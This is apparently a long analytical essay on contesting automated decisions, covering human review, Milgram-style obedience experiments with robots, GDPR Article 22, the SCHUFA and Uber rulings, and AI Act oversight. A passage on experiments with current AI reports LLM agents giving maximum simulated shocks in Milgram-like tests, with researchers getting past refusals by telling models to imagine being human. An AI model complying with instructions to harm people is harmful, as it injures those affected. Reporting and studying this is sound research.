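Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, assumes a program that never makes mistakes, to see which reasons for human judgement remain. Perfect performance would not settle whether the program had the right task or whose interests should have counted, so people could still object to the rule, even if no objection to its application could succeed. But Yao argues that they might no longer know how, because as acceptable results keep arriving, caseworkers and claimants get less practice in asking for reasons. Eventually an appeal route formally exists, but nobody can use it effectively. The argument is conceptual, and Yao did not measure any such loss.

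### When the reviewer asks the same machine

Danaher doubts that human review can solve the problem of opaque systems. If reviewers cannot interpret a program, they cannot check it. If only experts can interpret it, claimants and judges will have to take the experts' word, so experts will rule instead of algorithms. He also considers giving everyone an AI assistant to explain other people's algorithms, but worries that they would simply defer to the assistant. That deference matters less if the assistant only helps a claimant draft an objection that a competent reviewer then checks.

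A more ordinary version of the problem can arise even when the program is not opaque. A reviewer opens the file, finds the program's result there and confirms it. A second reviewer checks the first by opening the same file. If the program has wrongly refused 100 people, all 100 refusals will remain after any number of such reviews. If each reviewer instead had independent evidence and caught half of the remaining errors, 50 would remain after the first review and 25 after the second.

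The regress therefore stops once someone can compare the output with something the program did not produce. The rule in *Goldberg* that a reviewer must not have taken part in the decision suggests a similar rule for machines, that a program must not be the only evidence that its decision was right. An officer could have corrected Mr D's record by reading the tribunal's ruling, without understanding any code, and a lawyer could have shown from the statute that Colorado's limits on breast cancer patients were unlawful.

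Predictions are harder to challenge. If a program estimates that a mother is likely to harm her child, she can correct the facts that went into the estimate and argue that her postcode should not count against her. But no reviewer can check the estimate against an event that has not happened. On the contestability view, the case for treating such an output as binding is weakest, and officials should treat it as advice.

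### A political choice becomes private casework

Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, criticise individual appeals even when they work. They draw on research by Upturn, an American non-profit, into Medicaid's home care programmes, which help over five million people with tasks such as dressing and eating. States are under pressure to limit spending, and an algorithm that decides who qualifies lets them do it without changing the written regulations, a step that would require them to invite public comment. In Nebraska, consultants offered to adjust the algorithm so that fewer of the people already enrolled would qualify, and one of them called clear-cut eligibility "a myth". The researchers also compared the algorithms of five states and found that the same person got significantly different results under the same federal requirement.

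Someone who loses her care can ask for a hearing, but the hearing is about whether she qualifies, not whether the state should spend less on people like her. The hearing also takes up time her lawyer could spend on that larger question, and many free legal services are not allowed to bring class actions. If she wins, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal. This also weakens Citron's arithmetic, because a $50,000 expert is worth paying for if the agency corrects the program for everybody, but the expected gain falls back to $1,250 if it corrects only one woman's case.

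Osman and colleagues prefer collective challenges. In 2016, advocates in Arkansas fought an algorithm that had cut care hours for nearly half of the people on the programme. In 2018, Missouri published a draft of its algorithm before using it. Lawyers, care providers and technical experts worked out that it would end benefits for more than half of those receiving them. The final version removed far fewer people, though some still lost care they had received for years.

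Individual appeals still matter despite these examples, since a woman who will lose her carer next month cannot wait for a campaign. Appeals can also help bring wider change, as when twenty people's complaints about their own payments changed the procedure for welfare recipients across the United States. But the objection shows that the five conditions have to apply to the rule as well as to each use of it. People need notice that a state is about to adopt or change an algorithm, and reasons for it that they can dispute. They also need a body that can reject it before it takes effect, at a cost that people without lawyers can bear. Missouri came unusually close to meeting these conditions. Upturn's researchers sought records from all 50 states, got documents from fewer than half, and could examine the algorithms of only five. Four states refused outright, citing their contractors' proprietary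 interests.

Osman and colleagues would not be satisfied even then, because they want universal home care rather than a fairer test of who deserves it. But one can accept their criticism without sharing that aim. If a state correctly applies a formula that cuts a woman's hours, a fair hearing may oblige her to accept her score, but it does not oblige her to accept the number of hours attached to that score unless someone had to listen to people like her before the state chose the formula.

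## Whether people obey machines as they obey people

Wolff thought that people become conditioned to respond to printed forms and badges. If he was right, a program that produces convincing official letters should get much the same response as an official does, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey them. Psychologists have been testing something close to this since Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, but the boldest recent claim of this kind comes from the linguist Agustín Startari, who relies on analyzing texts.

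### Authority without a subject

In *AI Syntactic Power and Legitimacy* (2026), Startari argues that people treat some texts as binding simply because they have the form of official language. Such a text can have authority even if it is false, nobody issued it, and nobody will answer for the consequences. One of his examples is the sentence "It has been decided that treatment must proceed", which doesn't say who decided. He argues that hospital staff may act on it anyway because it resembles the sentences they usually act on. Language models can produce any number of such sentences.

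In *Obedience Without Command* (2025), Startari goes further and argues that obedience doesn't require even an official sentence. An accounting system rejects a report if the figures don't fit its fields, and a credit score settles a loan application before the officer has thought about it. He concludes that people obey most completely when there is no order, because they then have nothing to refuse.

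His examples do not support such a strong conclusion. An employee who cannot submit her report until the columns balance has no alternative, so her compliance is not necessarily obedience. The credit officer could recommend the loan, but Startari himself explains that she doesn't because she would be acting outside her institution's protocol and risking "liability or sanction", in which case she is responding to her employer.

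The claim about official language is harder to dismiss, and Startari has set out what would refute it:

- An institution regularly turns away texts that have the correct form, without knowing that a machine wrote them.
- Institutions routinely hold someone responsible for machine-made texts without having to find a human author, and do so in practice as well as in statute.
- Officials doing their ordinary work judge texts by whether they can verify them, however fluent the texts are.

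He reports that none of the fields he examined meets any of these conditions.

The condition about responsibility may be the closest to being met. The tribunal in *Moffatt* made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's answer without asking who had written it. *Moffatt* is only one small claims case, and the majority in Pintarich's case went the other way, but Startari accepts that if tribunals regularly followed *Moffatt*, he would have described a passing stage. The condition about rejected texts is much harder to meet, because an office has no obvious ground for rejecting a letter that looks exactly like the ones it accepts. It would have to check where the letter came from, perhaps by telephoning the office on the letterhead, and Startari leaves it unclear whether that would count.

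### The theorem on irreducible obedience

Startari's theorem on irreducible obedience is a separate claim, about models obeying people. He distinguishes output that does what an instruction asks from output produced because the model recognised the instruction as a command and treated it as binding. A reader can often check whether the output does what the instruction asked, but according to the theorem, no test can establish that a generative model recognised the instruction as a command.

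Suppose a hospital asks a model to list every drug that a patient must not take, and the list is complete. Startari's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot map the model's internal states onto the recognition of a command.
2. The model produces text by continuing statistical patterns.
3. Those patterns could yield a complete list even if the model recognised no command.
4. Nobody can therefore tell real obedience from a good imitation of it.

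With an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, a researcher can record every internal state. Startari replies that such a record would still not show that the model recognised a command. If so, the main difficulty is that nobody has said what would count as recognition. The same doubt arises about people. A clerk whose manager tells her to file a form may have been about to file it anyway, in which case Wolff would say that she had not obeyed. The manager can give different instructions and watch whether her behaviour changes, and a researcher can do the same with a model. This shows whether the instructions made a difference, but not whether the model treated them as binding. Startari calls the theorem a conjecture and says its proof still needs to be formalised so that a computer can check it.

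This body of work is largely self-published, through open archives and a small label's online platform. In a note to the 2026 edition of his book, Startari describes a plan to run 1,000 institutional prompts under each of five templates, to see whether the template changes who appears to hold the power to decide. He writes that the measurements are still pending. They will cover only what models write, so finding out whether readers obey it will require experiments on people.

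### Milgram's volunteers

Milgram's study at Yale, published in 1963, set the pattern for those experiments. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes his 40 volunteers, men aged 20 to 50 from a range of backgrounds. Each believed he was helping with research on memory. He played the "teacher" and had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. Whenever a teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue." According to CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, 65 per cent went to 450 volts, and everyone reached at least 300.

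Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, points out that the stern experimenter was a 31-year-old high school biology teacher in a technician's coat. This supports Startari's argument up to a point, since the volunteers had little to go on except his coat, his manner and a set of phrases. But those appearances reflected a real institution, since he was working for Milgram in a Yale laboratory, and the volunteers had agreed to take part.

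Psychologists also disagree about whether Milgram's volunteers were obeying. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that they were active followers who identified with science and wanted to be good subjects. This is close to Arendt's view that an adult who "obeys" an authority is supporting it. Critics reply that this does not fit Milgram's own account of how the volunteers behaved.

### A robot in charge

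Researchers at the University of Manitoba later replaced the shocks with a tedious task. They asked people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes and told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Anyone who tried to stop heard increasingly insistent prompts modelled on Milgram's. The experimenter was an actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and a robot 58 centimetres tall with a child's voice for the other half. The researchers introduced the robot as having advanced artificial intelligence.

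James Young and Derek Cormier, who worked on the experiment, report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86 per cent of participants continued to the end under the actor and 46 per cent under the robot. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken but kept renaming files anyway.

An operator in the next room controlled the robot's speech and gestures, according to the researchers quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*. They also suggested that participants might have transferred the robot's authority to a person. Even alone with the robot, a participant would still know that a university had put it there.

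Later experiments made this explanation more plausible. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared robots of different shapes. With the humanoid, 46 per cent of participants continued to the end, compared with 38 per cent for a disc-shaped robot and 50 per cent for a machine resembling a computer server. The researchers found no effect of shape, or of whether people believed the robot was acting on its own. They suspected that obedience depended on how much authority people thought the robot had. Obedience to the server-like machine probably had little to do with its manner and more to do with the position the researchers gave it.

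The best-known result in which people obeyed a robot as often as a person comes from Poland. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, repeated a milder version of Milgram's procedure in which a professor gave the orders to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons and the other two refused.

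This is weak evidence that people obey robots and professors equally. If 70 per cent of people would obey a robot and 90 per cent a professor, we would expect 14 and 18 people to obey in groups of 20, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The buttons also stopped at 150 volts, because researchers are no longer allowed to go higher. All of Milgram's volunteers went past that point, so a test that ends there can detect only the earliest refusals.

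In a more recent study, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues again asked participants to rename files, this time with a larger humanoid robot called Pepper giving the orders. SWPS University, where they work, reports that 75 per cent obeyed the human and 63 per cent the robot. Participants also worked more slowly and renamed fewer files under the robot, a difference that a count of refusals would mostly miss. On average, they took 82 seconds per file and renamed 224 files under the robot, compared with 23 seconds and 355 files under the human.

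Schneeberger and colleagues found no difference in obedience between people instructed by a human and people instructed by a virtual character on a screen. They asked people over a video link to carry out up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as the chicken dance, and about 45 per cent completed them all with either instructor.

| Experiment | Task | Obeyed a person to the end | Obeyed a machine to the end |
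|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram | Shocks up to 450 volts | 65% | Not tested |
| Manitoba, small robot | Renaming files | 86% | 46% |
| Schneeberger and colleagues | Embarrassing tasks | About 45% | About 45% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Maj and colleagues, Pepper | Renaming files | 75% | 63% |

Participants therefore obeyed machines between roughly half as much and just as much as they obeyed people. Even the lowest figures are high for machines that could do nothing to anyone who walked out. But none of these experiments isolates the effect of the order's form, because a research team was behind every machine. The participants could also see that they were dealing with a machine, whereas Startari's claim is about texts that readers take to be official.

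### When the order is wrong

Employees seem less willing to do something unethical for a machine than for a person. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four experiments in which a total of 1,701 participants received unethical instructions from either a human or an AI supervisor. Participants consistently followed the AI's instructions less, partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI. This fits Adams and Darwall's view that a command is something one person addresses to another, but the experiments show only how people react to a supposed mind, not whether they would be right to obey it.

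People may resist machines for reasons other than the chance that the machines are wrong. In *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people were also less likely to follow advice to behave well when it came from an AI. Participants worried less about an AI's opinion of them, and they followed its advice more when it seemed more human.

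Together these results suggest that machines exert less social pressure than people do, whether their instructions are proper or improper. Suppose a human supervisor gives 90 proper instructions and 10 improper ones, and employees follow 80 per cent of the proper ones and 60 per cent of the improper ones. They carry out 72 proper instructions and 6 improper ones. If both rates fall by ten percentage points under an AI supervisor, they carry out 63 and 5, which is nine fewer proper instructions and one fewer improper one.

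People sometimes follow a machine even when it is plainly mistaken. In an experiment on evacuating a burning building, which Science in Poland also describes, most people followed a robot toward a dark room with no visible exit. They had no reason to fear the robot's opinion of them, but they may have thought it had information they lacked.

### Following a machine one does not trust

Daan Weggemans makes that assumption central to his Leiden dissertation *Computer says no: understanding digital authority* (2025). He uses "digital authority" to mean a technology's capacity to produce output that people accept out of trust and respect, or are willing to treat as if they did. The term is descriptive, close to *de facto* authority, and leaves open whether people ought to accept the output.

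Weggemans's examples include a Belgian woman who set out on a one-hour drive to Brussels and followed her navigation system to Zagreb, stopping twice for petrol and sleeping in the car. In another case, tourists cycled into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam. One of them said afterwards that he had seen the red signs and thought he was not allowed to go there, but the navigation system had directed them to enter. Weggemans argues that trust cannot fully explain such cases, because people sometimes comply with a machine while believing it is wrong.

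His explanation is that people take the machine to have access to knowledge they lack. They assume somebody could produce the right fact or statistic if asked, so they never ask. This matters for irreducible obedience because a caseworker who accepts a score on this basis believes there is a reason for it and that someone else knows it. She can keep believing this even if no one in the organisation could state one.

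Weggemans relies on case studies, interviews and other people's research, and ran no experiments. His cases stand out because they went wrong, so they cannot show how common such deference is. Some also have a simpler explanation. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, the umpire seemed to think, as Roger Federer did, that a ball had landed out, but he accepted the electronic line call because he was applying the tournament's rules.

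Weggemans concludes that digital authority is fragile because most machines can only repeat themselves when someone refuses, and need people to explain the benefits of complying or to impose a penalty. The Manitoba robot had this limitation, and more than half of its participants left. He also holds that people respond to the technology itself and not to whoever is behind it, whereas the Manitoba researchers suspected that some participants were responding to a person behind the robot. Both may be right in different settings, since someone alone in a car with a navigation system has no experimenter to think of.

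### Experiments with current AI

Much of the recent work on obedience and current AI systems tests whether the AI obeys, rather than whether people obey it. Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa and his colleagues put AI agents, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, in the place of Milgram's teachers. CTech reports that 79 per cent of 80 runs ended at 450 volts, although the models later rated the stronger shocks as less moral. When a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) describes a similar test of 11 open-weight models.

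These experiments matter for anyone who gives instructions to models, but they don't measure how people respond to instructions from models. Startari would add that the experiments can show only that the models' outputs matched the instructions, not whether the models obeyed. The models may also have recognised one of the most famous experiments in psychology and continued the story as it usually goes.

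Even experiments on people and AI often use a substitute for the AI. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) examines whether people adjust their moral judgements to an AI's. Its participants believed that an autonomous system was doing the same task beside them, but they heard recorded messages in a robotic voice, which a member of the research team triggered in a set order. Recordings keep the sessions consistent, but they cannot respond to objections. A current language model can, so it may be much better than the Manitoba robot at persuading people to stay, though we cannot tell from the older robot studies whether it is.

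Earlier work on conformity, meaning going along with others without being ordered to, is also divided. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one team that repeated a classic test with robots found no significant conformity, another found that people went along with a group of robots, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist.

### Officials with a job to lose

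Caseworkers usually receive recommendations rather than orders, so much of the research on officials concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a program. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a program's advice even when it is good. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that the type of task and the degree of automation affect which tendency prevails, and that complex work and time pressure make people rely too much on the program.

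In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how often people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They ran two experiments on members of the Dutch public and one on civil servants, and found no greater deference to the algorithm. This finding is only comparative. If 40 in 100 officials accepted a wrong recommendation from a colleague and 40 in 100 accepted it from a program, the test would show no automation bias, even though 40 officials had got the case wrong on the program's advice.

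Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype one already holds. They found it among members of the public, for both human and algorithmic advice, but not among the civil servants. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the result may not hold at other times or in other countries.

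*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public responded to advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The public changed their judgements more often than the cadets in every condition. Cadets paid more attention to signs that the advice was reliable, such as error rates and testing, than to whether it came from an AI. Their training may explain this, but the comparison cannot establish it.

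*Algorithmic Decision Support and Organisational Responsibility* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. This is a problem for the institutional view, because a law that makes the minister the author of every output may make the officer who handles the file feel less responsible for checking it.

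An office differs from the laboratory in some ways that encourage obedience and others that discourage it. A participant in Manitoba lost nothing by leaving, whereas an official who defies a program may lose her job. Xu and colleagues found that people worry less about an AI's opinion of them, but an official knows that her manager may read the log of her decisions, which probably restores some of that worry. However, she has had time to learn where the program goes wrong, and she can ask a colleague. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* describes research in which employees felt able to refuse an unethical request when they knew that higher management would support them. The research concerned human supervisors, but the same support would presumably help someone who wanted to reject a program's score.

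Officials may comply with a program more often than laboratory volunteers do but obey it less, because some are obeying their employer and others only fear dismissal. The rate at which officials override a program does not distinguish among these motives, agreement, habit and lack of time.

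## Whether a human in the loop keeps a decision open

Courts and regulators in Europe have difficulty working out whether an employee judged a case or only passed on a program's result. EU law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, so organisations have an incentive to put an employee between the program and the person affected. If she examines the case and can change the result, the decision is still open when it reaches her, and the person affected can ask her to account for it. The decision is still automated if she only confirms the program's result, but her name on it makes it look like a human one.

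### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers automated decisions. It applies only when three conditions hold (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The organisation has to make a *decision* about an individual, such as stopping a particular woman's benefit. A program's forecast of next year's unemployment is not such a decision.

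The rule applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's reliability or performance at work. An organisation cannot escape the rule by adding an employee for show. Under the European guidelines summarised in Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to examine the data in the individual case.

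The decision must also have a *legal effect* on the person or affect him in a similarly significant way. Ending his contract has a legal effect. Refusing him a loan doesn't change his legal position, but it is serious enough to count. Choosing which advertisement he sees usually isn't serious enough. The process that ended Mr D's visa would probably have met all three conditions if an EU government had run it.

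An organisation may still let a computer decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

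A human can therefore intervene at two points. If someone really decides before the output takes effect, Article 22 does not apply. Under the exceptions, the computer decides, and a human may look at the case only if the affected person asks. Of Article 22's conditions, "solely" is the easiest for an organisation to change. A company can pay someone to press a button before a driver's account closes, but it cannot change the fact that a driver without an account earns nothing from the company.

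### When a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a human decision of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

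If only the lender had made a decision, nobody had to explain the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA, which did know, had decided nothing. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's view that this would create "a lacuna in legal protection". The Court relied on the German court's statement that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects.

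The Court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same low score to two banks. Officers at one bank refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with that score, and officers at the other refuse 60. The score is probably a decision about the first bank's applicants but not about the second's, although SCHUFA did the same thing for both and may not know how either bank uses its scores. Even a refusal rate of 98 percent does not show that officers defer to the score, because officers who check every application carefully and usually agree with an accurate score could refuse just as many. The Court did not have to consider this possibility because it took the German court's description of the banks' practice as given.

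The ruling complicates the lawyers' view that an institution is always the author of its outputs, because two institutions contributed to this decision. The lender refused the loan and is the author of the refusal in contract law, while SCHUFA is now answerable for the score behind it. This is an improvement for a woman trying to correct a mistake, since she can take her objection to the company that knows where the score came from.

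Other courts and regulators have applied Article 22 to similar checks. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual scores, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting sites.

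### What the person can find out

A right to an explanation is not much use if the explanation is a formula. In a case from Vienna, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract for €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the CJEU, an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. A second court had to enforce that decision and asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

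The CJEU ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that she could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that an organisation might instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to show them to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against hers. A national law cannot decide the matter in the company's favour in advance.

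Suppose an operator requires a score of 600, and an applicant has 580. A general leaflet about creditworthiness gives her nothing to dispute. But suppose the agency tells her that she would have scored 610 with one recent change of address instead of three. If she has moved only once, she can see that the agency has confused her with someone else and send in her tenancy agreement. The reviewer then has evidence from outside the program to check its output against. If she really has moved three times, the explanation will not change her score, but it lets her ask why moving house should count against her.

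### Two reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case concerning four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. Uber told the drivers that its decisions were final.

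A lower court had accepted the reviews by Uber employees as human decision-making, but the appeal court did not. Fountain Court (2023) reports that the appeal court held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the result for three of the drivers, and there was no evidence that it had contacted those drivers. The court held that Uber had decided these three cases solely by automated means. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) adds that the review team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures showing that the team talked to suspended drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently.

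The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is an imperfect test, since an employee can listen and then confirm what the software found. But it gives her evidence that the software lacked, whereas a second colleague looking at the same screen adds none.

In Pintarich, the Australian tax office avoided being bound by its letter because no human mind had reached a conclusion. Uber made almost the opposite argument, claiming that two people had reached a conclusion and so Article 22 did not apply. In both cases the organisation held nearly all the evidence about what its staff had thought. The Amsterdam court expected Uber to produce that evidence and ruled against it when it did not. Requiring the organisation to produce the evidence is the better rule, because a driver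 cannot know what Uber's staff did in Kraków.

Uber had also withheld information from the drivers, saying it would help people cheat its fraud checks. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions.

### The €825 million fine

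Three years later, on 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. It found that no human had reviewed the decisions. The case began when the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

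Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The French regulator, CNIL, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

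Uber denies part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed an account permanently without human review. The authority had not published its full decision when Kaamel analysed the case, so outsiders could not compare the evidence on permanent closures. But Uber does not deny the automatic suspensions, and even a few days without work may harm a driver who lives on each week's earnings.

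There is a reasonable case for suspending a driver quickly, because one who really is cheating passengers can cheat more of them while someone deliberates. Banks freeze payment cards for the same reason. But the need for speed justifies an automatic suspension only for as long as it takes a person to look at the file. It doesn't justify automatic action on low ratings, which build up over many trips and which an employee could check before the software acted.

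Verdier's word "first" matters because an appeal afterwards does not make the original decision any less automated, as Kaamel points out. Uber says that drivers can now appeal against its decisions. These appeals would matter more if Uber could rely on one of the exceptions, such as the one for contracts, because drivers would then have the right to ask for human intervention after the decision. The authority did not say in its announcement whether Uber tried to rely on one.

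European regulators may fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches of this kind. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. PPC Land calculates that Uber's fine was 1.85 per cent of turnover and 46 per cent of the maximum. Uber says the fine is disproportionate, partly because it closed the accounts of only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and other kinds of decision, such as suspensions for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total.

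Uber has appealed, and told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the authority accepts that Uber has since changed its practices. The fine may be changed or annulled. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

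### Decisions too small to review

A Dutch foundation, WIE International, wants to apply Article 22 to much smaller decisions. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons in a collective action against Uber, it argues that the company breaks the law whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver to offer it to. Preliminary estimates that the foundation commissioned from the economic consultancy Oxera suggest that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset the share was 66.7 per cent and the average loss £5,337.

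If the foundation is right about the law, it is hard to see what a human in the loop could do. If a driver receives 40 offers a day, an employee who spent two minutes on each would need 80 minutes a day for that driver alone, and passengers would not wait for her. She would also find little to object to in any one offer, because the loss comes from thousands of offers that are each slightly too low. A person could usefully review the pricing method, or a sample of results over several months, but she would then be judging a rule rather than deciding a case. Uber has good reason to argue that a single fare does not significantly affect anyone, and the outcome may depend on whether the court considers the fares one by one or together.

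### Moving the human being to afterwards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more ways to justify automated decisions. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a company can now rely on its "legitimate interests", which Article 22 does not allow. It has to tell people about its automated decisions and offer a way to contest them that includes human review. The law firm adds that the change does not mean Uber's process would have been legal in Britain. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

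The Act also defines a solely automated decision more directly than the GDPR does, as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far profiling produced the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had explained the earlier law in similar terms. Its guidance distinguished a person who weighs the output and has discretion to alter it from one who simply applies it, and called the second kind of involvement a token gesture. But ministers can now specify by regulation when involvement counts as meaningful, and they could either rule out a quick click or declare it sufficient. Australia's disability bill, which would have let a computer form "a state of mind" by definition, raises a similar worry.

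The European Commission has also proposed loosening the EU rule. Its Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The new text would state that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. This would affect the exception for contracts, because a driver can currently argue that automation was not *necessary* when an employee could have done the same work. The rewording was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber, and PPC Land notes that the analysis would have been different had it been law.

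EU law on platform work is moving in the opposite direction. Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account. Under Article 11, the platform must give reasons and, in principle, answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. For Uber's drivers, the directive may soon matter more than the wording of Article 22.

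| Rule | When a human being comes in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Before a significant decision, or on request afterwards if an exception applies | In force; the Commission has proposed to reword it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Often only on request afterwards | Passed; ministers may define "meaningful" |
| Platform Work Directive | Before a platform restricts, suspends or closes an account | The deadline for national laws has just passed |
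| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Main duties start in December 2027 |

Review on request helps only people who know they can ask for it, however good the reviewer is. The Dutch authority's survey, published in April 2026, found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

### Supervising the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for recruitment, credit and public benefits. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns a decision about one person, whereas Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and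 to stop the system. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

A company cannot avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. According to the National Law Review, a system for assessing employees may be high-risk even if a manager formally makes that decision. The Act therefore covers many decisions that an organisation could truthfully tell a court were not solely automated.

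These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed them until 2 December 2027 for most of the uses described here. Until then, a woman whose employer uses such a system has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

Article 14 does more to ensure that reviewers can intervene than that they will. A maker can provide an override button and warn users about automation bias, but whether employees use the button depends on how many cases the organisation that bought the system gives them and how it reacts when they disagree with the system. Neither article requires the organisation to publish how many errors its reviewers catch.

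### How reviewers behave

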